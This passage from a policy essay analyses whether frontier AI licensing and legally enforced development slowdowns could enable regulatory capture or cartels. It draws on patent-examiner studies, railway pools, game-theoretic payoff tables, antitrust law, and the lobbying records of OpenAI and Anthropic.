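Patent examiners can go on to work for many law firms, but an official who specialises in frontier models may have only about five leading developers to choose from, all of them applicants for licences. If patent examiners were lenient towards every firm where they might have worked, AI officials could be lenient towards all five developers. A small newcomer with few well-paid jobs to offer would get normal treatment, so the revolving door could also protect the leading developers from competition.

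A promising start-up might be just as attractive, though, because shares in a small company can gain more value than shares in a large one. An official could also leave to found a company. The leading developers' advantage depends on whether specialists expect to do better at those companies than at a newcomer.

The potential rewards of leaving are also larger than in the patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that examiners typically earn about $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, and that those who become patent attorneys can start at up to $160,000. Suppose that leaving is worth an extra $60,000 a year, or $240,000 over four years. If one strict decision lowers the chance of a job offer by five percentage points, it costs the examiner $12,000 on average. Now suppose, for illustration, that an AI official could expect an extra $4 million over four years, mostly in shares. The same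 decision would cost $200,000 on average, perhaps more than a year's government salary, so equity could make leniency much more tempting.

An official who moves into government and keeps shares in a former employer gains as soon as a decision raises the shares' value, even if the official doesn't plan to return.

Licensing could make officials less dependent on developers for future jobs by creating other employers, such as the auditors that Illinois will require and the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. Former officials could also work for law firms and insurers. But these employers sell help with compliance, so their business grows as the rules get more complex. Officials who planned to join them would have less reason to please developers but more reason to write complicated requirements.

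The agency might also lose its best people when it needs them most. Lucca and colleagues found that more bank regulators left for the private sector during economic booms, and that those with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others. About 88 per cent of regulators who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. An agency regulating a fast-growing industry with scarce specialists should expect a similar problem.

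### How could anyone tell?

A patent-style study would need a record of which official made each decision, what the applicant got, and where the official worked before and afterwards. Approval rates alone would not be enough, because an agency would license so few models. Suppose it made 20 decisions a year for ten years, and officials who later joined the applicant made half of them. If those officials approved 73 per cent of models and the others 63 per cent, the difference would be only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. The patent study had about five thousand times as many decisions as this agency would make in the decade.

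Researchers could learn more from the smaller decisions within each review, such as how often an official asked for another test, accepted the developer's own results, or shortened a waiting period. Comparing how the same official treated several developers would help separate favouritism from general leniency. If favours explained the differences in treatment, those differences should grow when a developer was hiring and shrink when it was cutting staff. Researchers could also check whether models caused more incidents when the officials who approved them later joined the developer. Incidents would serve the same purpose here as citations do in the patent study.

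An agency could test for cultural capture by giving the same safety evidence to two groups of reviewers and hiding the developer's name from one of them. If former employees of a developer rated its evidence more highly only when they knew where it came from, loyalty or shared assumptions would explain the difference better than expertise. Reviewers might recognise a developer's methods, so the agency would first need to rewrite the files in a common format.

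Outsiders can't do much of this with the current American centre. It has no licensing decisions to study, and ABC News reports that it has stopped publishing its research, so they can't compare its findings with what later happened to the models it tested.

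## Could a legally enforced slowdown work as a cartel?

A legal limit on how fast the leading developers improve their models might restrict competition among them, which an entry licence would not do. Companies that agree to compete less form a cartel. Cartels often break down because nobody can make the members keep to the agreement, but a law could enforce it.

### Why cartels break down

Stigler (1964) assumed that sellers in an oligopoly, a market with few sellers, want to collude, and asked why they succeed in some industries and fail in others. He attributed the failures to a lack of information. Each cartel member can earn more by secretly cutting its price while the others keep theirs high, and a seller that loses customers can't easily tell whether a rival has cheated or it has just been unlucky.

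Dennis Carlton and Sam Peltzman, in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010), compare this to a dice game in which a player should lose about 15 rounds in 50. A fair die would produce 20 or more losses about one time in twelve, so a player who loses 20 has little reason to accuse anyone. Losing 400 rounds in 1,000 is the same rate but would practically never happen by chance.

Developers that agreed to slow down would have even less evidence of cheating. A rival that released a surprisingly good model might have broken the agreement or had a good idea, and new frontier models come out too rarely to provide hundreds of rounds of evidence. Inspection would work better. In September Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", citing the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because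 the government requires them, and that industry captures monitors who have no such backing. If he is right, a slowdown needs the state to detect cheating as well as to punish it.

### The railways and the Interstate Commerce Commission

American railways tried to run cartels before they had a federal regulator. According to Glock's *Productive Railroad Cooperation*, their "pools" organised competing lines to keep rates high and prevent discounts. The best-studied is the Joint Executive Committee of the 1880s, which operated openly because no federal law yet prohibited it. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) estimated the railways' margins from grain prices in Chicago and New York, and found that in stable periods they matched successful collusion. But those periods ended in price wars. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) found some support for a theory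 derived from Stigler's, in which members can't distinguish cheating from weak demand and so punish each other for both.

Some railway managers wanted the government to hold the pools together. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard writes in the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* that the pools' executives generally agreed on this by 1879. He quotes a federal statistician, Joseph Nimmo, who reported that year that managers favoured "a confederation of the railroads under governmental sanction and control". Nimmo's report is better evidence than Rothbard's summary because Nimmo was writing at the time and had no theory of cartels to defend.

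Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, and historians disagree about whom it served. The older view is that the commission protected the businesses that shipped freight. Gabriel Kolko and Paul MacAvoy argued in separate 1965 works that it propped up the railways' monopolies.

The 1887 law did not give the managers what Nimmo said they wanted. Glock notes that it and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 effectively banned the pools. The new commission was also weak. Landry and Stone write in *The Trans-Missouri Case* that the Supreme Court cut back its powers in a series of cases over the next decade. But the 1887 law also made railways publish their rates and charge only those rates, which would help any cartel trying to prevent secret discounts. In 1920 Congress went further, letting the commission set minimum rates and approve pools. The railways' first regulator was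 therefore poor at enforcing a cartel to begin with, and became better at it about forty years after the managers had asked for such a regulator.

### The same payoffs for a cartel and a safety agreement

Suppose two leading developers each decide whether to race or slow down. The table gives illustrative profits, with the first developer's profit listed first.

| | Second company slows | Second company races |
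|---|---|---|
| First company slows | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| First company races | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If the second company slows down, the first earns 8 by racing and 6 by slowing. If the second races, the first earns 4 by racing and 2 by slowing. Racing pays 2 more in either case, so both companies race and earn 4 each, although each would earn 6 if both slowed down.

They might manage a slowdown without the state if they face this choice repeatedly and each threatens to race for ever once it catches the other cheating. A cheat then gains 2 in every period before the discovery and loses 2 in every period after it. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now, and let *k* be the number of periods before discovery. Keeping the agreement pays if

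δᵏ ≥ ½

If δ is 0.8, the agreement survives when cheating is detected within three periods and fails when detection takes four. The threat of punishment is also useless if a firm could win the race outright by cheating, since there would be no later periods in which to punish it. AI that rapidly improves itself might make such a win possible.

A state can use a fine instead. If it catches a company that races with probability *q* and fines it *F*, slowing down becomes the better choice, whatever the other company does, when

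qF > 2

A regulator that caught half the cheats would need a fine above 4.

This analysis applies regardless of why the companies earn more when both slow down. In a profit cartel, they might save on research and charge more for ageing products, while in a safety agreement they might avoid a disaster that would ruin them too. The two affect everyone else differently. Suppose customers lose 7 in both cases because better models arrive later, but the safety agreement also reduces a danger to the public by an amount worth 10.

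| | Companies | Customers | Public safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit cartel | +4 | −7 | 0 | −3 |
| Safety agreement | +4 | −7 | +10 | +7 |

With these numbers, a slowdown is worth having if it improves public safety by more than 3. A company's eagerness to sign isn't evidence either way, because the company gains 2 under both agreements.

### Who would gain from a wait?

An ordinary cartel sells less at a higher price. The 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's November plan would instead delay a company's use of a new model in its own AI research, so customers would lose mainly because models would improve more slowly.

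The effect on competition may be small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by about four months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results come from a single forecasting model, but the reason the delays are short is sound. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait far too short to make the race safe. A wait that weak would not do much to suppress competition either.

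A longer or stricter slowdown could change who is ahead, depending on which companies it covers. Suppose the leader and a follower both improve by one point a month, and the follower is four points, or four months, behind. A rule then slows the companies it covers to 0.75 points a month. If it covers only the leader, the follower draws level after 16 months. If it covers both, the gap stays at four points, but the leader's head start grows to more than five months because the follower takes that long to improve by four points.

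Amodei told an investor on X in August that Anthropic's preferred version would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". He wrote that this would hurt the leading developers' business and help challengers, including open-weight developers. The example supports him if the law is written that way. But in September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements can be true if the leaders keep their positions relative to each other while losing ground to the companies behind them. In Gould and Bostock's forecast, an exempt follower would gain only about four months on the leaders by the time superintelligence arrived, so one that started a year behind would not catch up.

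Leaders could still gain from a slowdown if it saved them enough money. Suppose it cuts a leader's yearly research spending from $10 billion to $7 billion. If its rivals slow down too, the leader keeps the $3 billion. If exempt followers catch up and the extra competition costs it $5 billion in profit, it loses $2 billion overall. A waiting period might save much less, because a developer could spend just as heavily on research with its older model.

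A ceiling on capability would save companies more, because nobody would have a reason to train a model beyond it. But it would also let followers catch up with the leaders, and companies selling equally capable models usually have to compete on price. The leaders would avoid that competition if the ceiling rose only for companies with safety evidence that newcomers couldn't afford to produce.

| Feature of the rule | Leaders keep their position if | Followers catch up if |
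|---|---|---|
| Who must slow down | It covers every serious developer equally | It covers only models that advance the frontier |
| Entry | A costly licence keeps newcomers out | Newcomers can train freely up to the frontier |
| Open-weight and foreign models | The law covers them effectively | Customers can still switch to them |
| Ceiling on capability | It rises for companies with expensive safety evidence | It stays in place long enough for others to reach it |

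Anthropic's voluntary wait, as quoted by Häggström, applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". A law with the same wording would help followers and give a company in second place a reason to stay just behind the leader, where it could use each new model immediately. That would weaken competition for the lead without any agreement between companies.

Investors did not treat the announcement as bad news. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading in one company is weak evidence, especially as the shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. If investors expected a cartel, the other leading developers' shares should also have risen, and those of their chip suppliers might have fallen.

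### Do companies need permission to slow down?

According to Constantin, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it".

He is right about a company that acts alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and a company deciding for itself hasn't made one. But two rivals that agreed not to build something would take a serious legal risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually judge agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms, but condemn a few kinds outright. These include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause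 looks like one. Courts might not accept safety as a justification. When an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding as a protection for the public, the Supreme Court called that defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and others then pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself. It is higher if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, and highest if they sign a formal agreement with each other. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause effective, which the cartels Stigler described lacked, would also prove an illegal agreement.

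Sacks's critics reply that no company will slow down alone, because in the payoff table it would earn 2 while its rival earned 8. The evidence mostly supports them. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and no developer paused. Anthropic has argued that a company that stopped alone would only change which company led. But Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait alone, and Parekh reports that it is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Companies will apparently accept a short delay without a promise from their rivals. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait at least four times as long as the one his company chose.

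Accounts differ on how much antitrust relief the AI companies have sought. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay said certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill before the pacing debate began. Congress had not enacted any exemption by 18 September.

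A narrow waiver to discuss test results would do little to help a cartel, but a broader one to agree on the pace of development would let companies stop competing on that pace.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objects to companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He says they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). This fits the theory well, because a successful cartel has to stop its members from cheating and keep out newcomers attracted by its profits. An antitrust exemption would help the companies prevent cheating, and a costly licence would help them keep out newcomers. The objection is weaker against a rule that leaves companies behind the leaders free to catch up.

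Critics on the left reach a similar conclusion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Antitrust specialists are more moderate. Most of those who responded in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another opposed an exemption because they thought regulating AI in advance would be better, so it is possible to reject Amodei's waiver and still support his law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes already leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate implies.

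A court may have to decide part of this question. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. The consumers would still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and chief executives may praise the same idea in public without having made one.

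If Congress ordered the slowdown itself, most of this dispute would disappear. Felstead points out that obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy, so developers would need no antitrust waiver to comply. But their customers would lose the chance to challenge the slowdown on antitrust grounds, even if it lasted longer than safety required.

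## Do leading developers ask for the rules the theory predicts?

The consumers suing over the slowdown have to rely on essays and posts to infer what the companies want. Draft rules are better evidence because it is clear whether a clause lets the government stop a release. A developer might support regulation to keep rivals out, to prevent stricter rules, or because it fears a catastrophe, and each motive should lead it to ask for different clauses.

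A developer that wants entry-barrier capture would support licences that are costly for competitors trying to catch up and exempt the models it already sells. A developer that wants weak-rule capture would support light federal requirements that override stronger state laws. A developer sincerely concerned about risk would support rules that cost it money and exempt small rivals, as long as those rivals' models are less dangerous.

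| Request | Entry-barrier capture | Weak-rule capture | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some federal regulation | Yes | Yes, if it is light | Yes |
| Tests the developer already runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption for small developers | Only as a concession | Indifferent | Yes, if their models are less dangerous |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, if proving safety is costly | No | Yes |
| Limits on models already on sale | No | No | Yes |
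| Federal override of state laws | Only if it burdens rivals more | Yes, even if the federal law is weaker | Only if the federal law is at least as strong |

A developer's support for some federal law, or for tests it already runs, doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A cautious developer would support such tests because it believes in them, a ruthless one because it wants its rivals to pay for them, and one that fears a stricter law because it can offer them as a substitute. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, which would spare them new spending and force competitors to match them. Exemptions for small developers are also weak evidence, since Peltzman's model predicts such concessions even from a regulator that favours the industry.

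The other requests are more informative about developers' motives. Sincere concern is the only motive that clearly predicts a developer will accept limits on models it already sells, and a developer seeking weak rules should not want the government to be able to stop a release. But companies also adjust their requests to what they think legislators will pass, so even these requests are imperfect evidence of what they want.

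### A licence in 2023 and a fight in 2024

In May 2023, Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences. This would have suited a company that wanted to slow down newcomers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also backed licensing and compared it to a driving licence, according to Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. But Altman also told the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source developers, which is consistent with sincere concern. His short answer to Senator Kennedy left unclear whether GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, would have needed a licence.

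Altman's request for a licence is the opposite of what weak-rule capture predicts, unless he thought Congress would never create one. There is some reason to suspect that he did. In 2022, OpenAI told European officials that they should not treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI Act. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

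California's SB 1047 tested the companies' support the following year. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and included the expensive duties that legislators later left out of SB 53. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes that large parts of the industry fought even this narrow bill "with all their might". OpenAI opposed the bill that August, arguing that Congress, not a state, should handle the risks from such models.

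Anthropic took a middle position. It asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and most enforcement that would take place before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes a letter in which he also wrote that the newness of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

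The leading developers' opposition to SB 1047 is only modest evidence against the entry-barrier explanation. Developers who mainly wanted barriers should have been keener on the bill, but its high threshold meant that most of the cost would have fallen on them and few small rivals would have had to pay anything, so even a developer looking for a barrier had little to gain. The opposition fits weak-rule capture better, although a company could also have sincerely believed that California was writing bad rules about immature tests.

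The companies were friendlier to SB 53 in 2025, but the law required much less. Anthropic supported it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or agreed to work with federal evaluators. SB 53 mostly requires the kinds of disclosures that the leading developers were already making, so all three explanations predict that they would accept it.

### Two proposals eight days apart

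The most detailed evidence dates from June 2026, when two leading developers published competing plans for a federal law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on 2 June, and Anthropic (2026) released the full text of its framework on 10 June.

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests a model | The federal evaluation centre, CAISI, before release | The developer and an independent evaluator |
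| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer, unless an agency or court stops it |
| If the evaluation isn't finished | The developer may release once CAISI's deadline has passed | The agency may seek a fine or a ban on further releases |
| Models already on sale | Incident reports, and new tests for some later versions | The agency may restrict their use in extreme cases |
| State laws on the same risks | Congress overrides them once a federal framework is in place | Congress leaves them alone unless federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's framework |
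| Lawsuits | No blanket protection | Compliance gives no protection under state law |

OpenAI had therefore gone from asking for a licensing requirement to asking that the evaluator's role be "not to approve or block deployments". A developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded, but it could release the model whatever the findings. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

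This comes close to what weak-rule capture predicts. In July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer set out the company's position more fully in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He urged states to pass laws that mirror one another, warned against "policy creep", and wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Under the two documents together, states would not carry out those reviews and the federal evaluator could not act on its own results, so no government would have a routine power to stop a dangerous release.

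Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, goes through the plan clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title. Khan thinks that if Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI had working methods, rules already in force would disappear with nothing usable to replace them. OpenAI says the federal framework should be "in place" when the override happens, but doesn't say how anyone would tell that it is.

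Khan also offers a more charitable explanation. Some people don't want a single government censor between a company and the public, which Khan considers a legitimate value. OpenAI's plan would also impose real duties on OpenAI, including annual outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, and the company could have asked for less if it wanted only weak rules.

OpenAI's plan is harder to explain as an attempt to build a barrier to entry. Competition had grown since 2023, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI fell by about 80 per cent. A barrier should have become more valuable to OpenAI as prices fell, yet the company stopped asking for licensing. It may have decided that Congress would never pass a licensing law, or that a hostile administration might use one against it. One clause could still hurt some rivals. OpenAI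 wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. An American start-up could probably obtain one more easily than a Chinese developer.

OpenAI also wanted CAISI, a civilian body, to lead the testing, whereas the White House had put the National Security Agency in charge, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). CAISI would develop its methods with the developers, which could make it easier to influence, but a civilian agency can also publish more of its work than an intelligence agency can.

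Anthropic's framework fits sincere concern better than OpenAI's does. The agency could restrict models that Anthropic is already selling, states would keep their laws if Congress passed something weak, and people could still sue. None of this helps a company that wants to protect its current products. But Anthropic offers several options for the blocking power and says legislators could begin with a lighter version. Under one option, the agency could step in only for listed violations, such as a missing report or a finding of significant risk by the developer or its evaluator, and could not act on its own judgement of a model's risk. A lenient evaluator could then leave the agency with no grounds to act. Anthropic recognises that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

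Some of the framework also fits entry-barrier capture. Anthropic wants a channel through which the largest developers can report distillation attacks to the agency and to each other. In these attacks, someone trains a model on another model's outputs without permission. The channel would protect secrets that could be dangerous if misused, but it would also make it harder for followers to catch up cheaply.

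The timing does not distinguish between the explanations. In 2024 Anthropic warned against legislating too early, and by 2026 it wanted the government to be able to stop model releases. Anthropic attributes its tougher position to faster progress, and cites one of its own models, which found thousands of serious software flaws. But Anthropic also moved from challenger to leader in those two years, and a leader gains more from a barrier to entry.

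### What did 17 experts fear?

Companies' published requests leave out what their lobbyists say in private. To learn about this private lobbying, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most worked in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

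| Channel of influence | How it works | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and computing power that shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or choosing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
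| Media capture | Sponsored content and close ties with journalists | 7 |

Much of the agenda-setting the experts described aimed to prevent rules. Companies told officials that regulation would make America lose an "arms race" with China, or that the country had to choose between safety and innovation. They also drew discussions into technical detail. The former staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military will always have more of them.

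Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One thought that developers' products were not yet commercially successful enough to be worth protecting. The other thought that regulatory barriers were minor compared with "billion-dollar training runs", as the compliance estimates also suggest. Most did not think US policy had been captured, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has already happened.

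The counts show how many experts raised a channel after seeing it on a list, not how much it changed any policy. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and people in advocacy groups may overestimate the influence of the companies they argue with. The experts also disagreed about the goals of regulation. They named 14, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview, so they might not have agreed on which outcomes would count as capture.

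When the interviews took place, no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Several US states now have frontier AI laws. The leading developers also now have large revenues to protect, which removes one expert's reason for doubting the entry-barrier explanation. Federal policy has changed direction twice. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute and said that its standards would no longer limit innovators. Less than a year later the same body was preparing to review models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Nobody seems to have repeated the interviews, so it isn't clear whether most experts would still say that policy is not captured.

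A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), found the same emphasis on weak rules. It drew up a list of 27 capture mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, most of them Reuters reports published around three international AI summits. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

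These numbers depend heavily on the choice of articles and on the readers' judgement. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample. The two readers of each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles before they discussed their differences. The list also includes lobbying whether or not it made a rule worse, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their study is better evidence about which arguments companies use than about whether those arguments work.

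### Safety work as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge explain how a company's safety work can weaken regulation. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that programmers can use code to reduce the burden of obeying the law, by avoiding an existing rule or by changing future ones.

Their main example of changing future rules is model testing. Developers promise to add safeguards once tests show a model has reached a certain capability level, and they call the tests rigorous enough to support that promise. When a legislature proposes binding rules, they call the same tests too new to write into law. Governments then pay for more research into testing, which makes the voluntary promises look more credible and a law look less urgent. In 2023, OpenAI told the US government that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that officials should help them mature. Amodei argued much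 the same about SB 1047 a year later.

The two descriptions don't necessarily conflict, because a test can be good enough to guide a company that can change it next week and still be too unreliable for a statute that may last for decades. Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety work is useless or that developers do it in bad faith. It would be a better sign of bad faith if a company kept calling tests too immature for legal use while relying on them to release ever more capable models. By that standard, Anthropic looks better in 2026 than it did in 2024, because it now wants test results to have legal consequences.

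### Bootleggers and Baptists

Free-market critics think safety arguments push the law the other way, towards rules that are too strict. Their favourite theory comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who named it in 1983 after American laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from having their legal competitors closed for a day. Politicians could help the bootleggers while citing only the Baptists' reasons, and the two groups never had to meet. Yandle thinks regulation is especially likely to last when it has both kinds of supporter.

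Yandle himself applied the theory to AI in Reason magazine. He writes that Altman's warnings about extinction supply the moral argument, and that OpenAI would profit if it helped set the standards everyone else had to meet. He acknowledges that Altman may be sincere, but this makes little difference in his theory because a company can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

The R Street Institute extends the argument to the wider AI safety movement. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, but thinks their fears give the leading developers moral cover for rules that burden smaller firms. It also suggests that the developers may want such rules to protect them from competition, since five or six companies have taken turns in the lead and about ten more are close behind.

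This establishes that the leading developers have a motive and an opportunity. But R Street doesn't identify a clause that a developer asked for and that would burden small rivals more than safety requires. It mentions strict bills in New York, California and Illinois without checking which companies supported them, and the largest developers fought the strictest California bill. Without that check, the theory can fit almost any safety law, because nearly all of them have sincere supporters and someone who profits.

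The comparison also fails in one respect, because Sunday bans cost the bootleggers nothing, as they were already selling illegally, while a frontier licence would bind the leading developers themselves. To predict which licence they would want, Yandle's theory must also account for how much each licence would raise rivals' costs relative to their own.

The R Street Institute would prefer private governance, in which insurers, voluntary standards bodies and paid certifiers compete to provide rules. One of its examples is the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded. It also cites credit-rating agencies as a model, but Yew and Judge cite them as a warning, because banks paid the agencies to rate the banks' own bonds, which gave the agencies a strong reason to rate them generously. Leaving safety to industry-funded bodies would reduce the risk of entry barriers but increase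 the risk of weak rules.

Metcalf, in a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on Baptists. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the article argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, and it describes the injustices that could follow. That possibility is a good reason to examine any safety law closely, but since 2023 the companies have tried to soften rules more often than to tighten them.

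### What do the accusers want?

The people who allege capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate accusations that serve the accuser are sincere, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and executives at companies that release or host open-weight models. Investors in young AI companies gain if no licence exists, as do open-weight developers, whose models are hard to withdraw.

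Investors' requests can be tested in the same way as the leading developers'. An investor mainly worried about small companies should accept a law that binds only the largest ones, but one who wants no regulation should oppose it. Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, although the bill's $100 million threshold would have spared most start-ups. In 2023 the firm had promised to fund candidates who shared its views on technology, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

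This looks like a preference for weak rules, but the firm could also have honestly feared that larger companies would stop releasing the open-weight models that exempt start-ups use.

Open-weight developers have asked for exemptions of their own. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047 for "responsible developers" who took adequate precautions. In 2021, Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. Yew and Judge point out that "open source" has no agreed definition for AI, so a company can try to qualify for the exemption by defining the term in its favor. An exemption for small research models would fit a concern for open science, but exempting a frontier model simply because anyone can download it fits self-interest better, since being downloadable doesn't make a model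 less dangerous.

Leading developers sometimes work with the people who accuse them of seeking regulatory capture. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, joined Andreessen Horowitz in setting up a political committee to promote "industry-friendly policies", according to Birhane and colleagues. If OpenAI wants strict licences to keep out start-ups, it is unclear why its president would fund the same campaign as the start-ups' investors.

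Supporters of licensing can also have a stake. Independent evaluators would get more work, and advocacy groups that warn about AI might find it easier to raise money if the government agreed with them. Some critics, such as the journalist Noah, have no obvious market to protect. A critic's financial interests don't determine whether his argument is correct, so Sacks could be right about fixed costs despite his investments.

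### Why motive doesn't settle a rule's effect

One clause would let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI may want this because it hopes to escape supervision or because it sincerely fears a slow bureaucracy. Either way, the clause would protect newcomers from costly delays and let developers release untested models whenever CAISI was overloaded.

The harm would depend on CAISI's capacity. If developers submitted 20 models a year and CAISI could finish only 15 evaluations on time, five models would be released without a completed evaluation. If Congress paid for enough staff to evaluate all 20, the clause would almost never apply. Khan suggests another solution, a limited extension when CAISI is late, which would catch more dangerous models but make newcomers wait longer. Legislators can compare these versions without knowing what OpenAI intended.

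A company's motives help to predict what it will do next. A developer that wants a barrier to entry will probably ask for costlier tests when an agency writes the detailed rules, and one that wants weak rules will probably lobby against the agency's budget. But a law can outlast the motives of the people who asked for it. If Congress had passed Altman's licensing proposal in 2023, the United States would have had a licensing agency three years later that OpenAI no longer wanted.

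## Can a licensing law be designed against capture by firms or officials?

The power to license gives officials something valuable to grant or withhold, so a law has to guard against them as well as developers. Stigler and Peltzman mostly studied politicians who do an industry favours in return for support. In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), the law professor Fred McChesney added that politicians can profit by threatening to harm a firm and then relenting, which he called rent extraction. Rent extraction isn't regulatory capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the industry is the victim, but the same licence can make both possible.

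Rent extraction leaves little evidence. A legislator proposes a costly rule, the firms it would hurt offer money or support, and the legislator lets the proposal die. Because the law hasn't changed, a study of laws and prices would miss the exchange. One of McChesney's examples is a Federal Trade Commission rule that would have made used-car dealers tell buyers about known defects. Congress vetoed the rule in 1982, and the dealers' association gave money to most of the House members who had voted for the veto and ran again that year. But the payments would look the same if this were weak-rule capture, with the dealers buying relief from a rule that the commission sincerely wanted.

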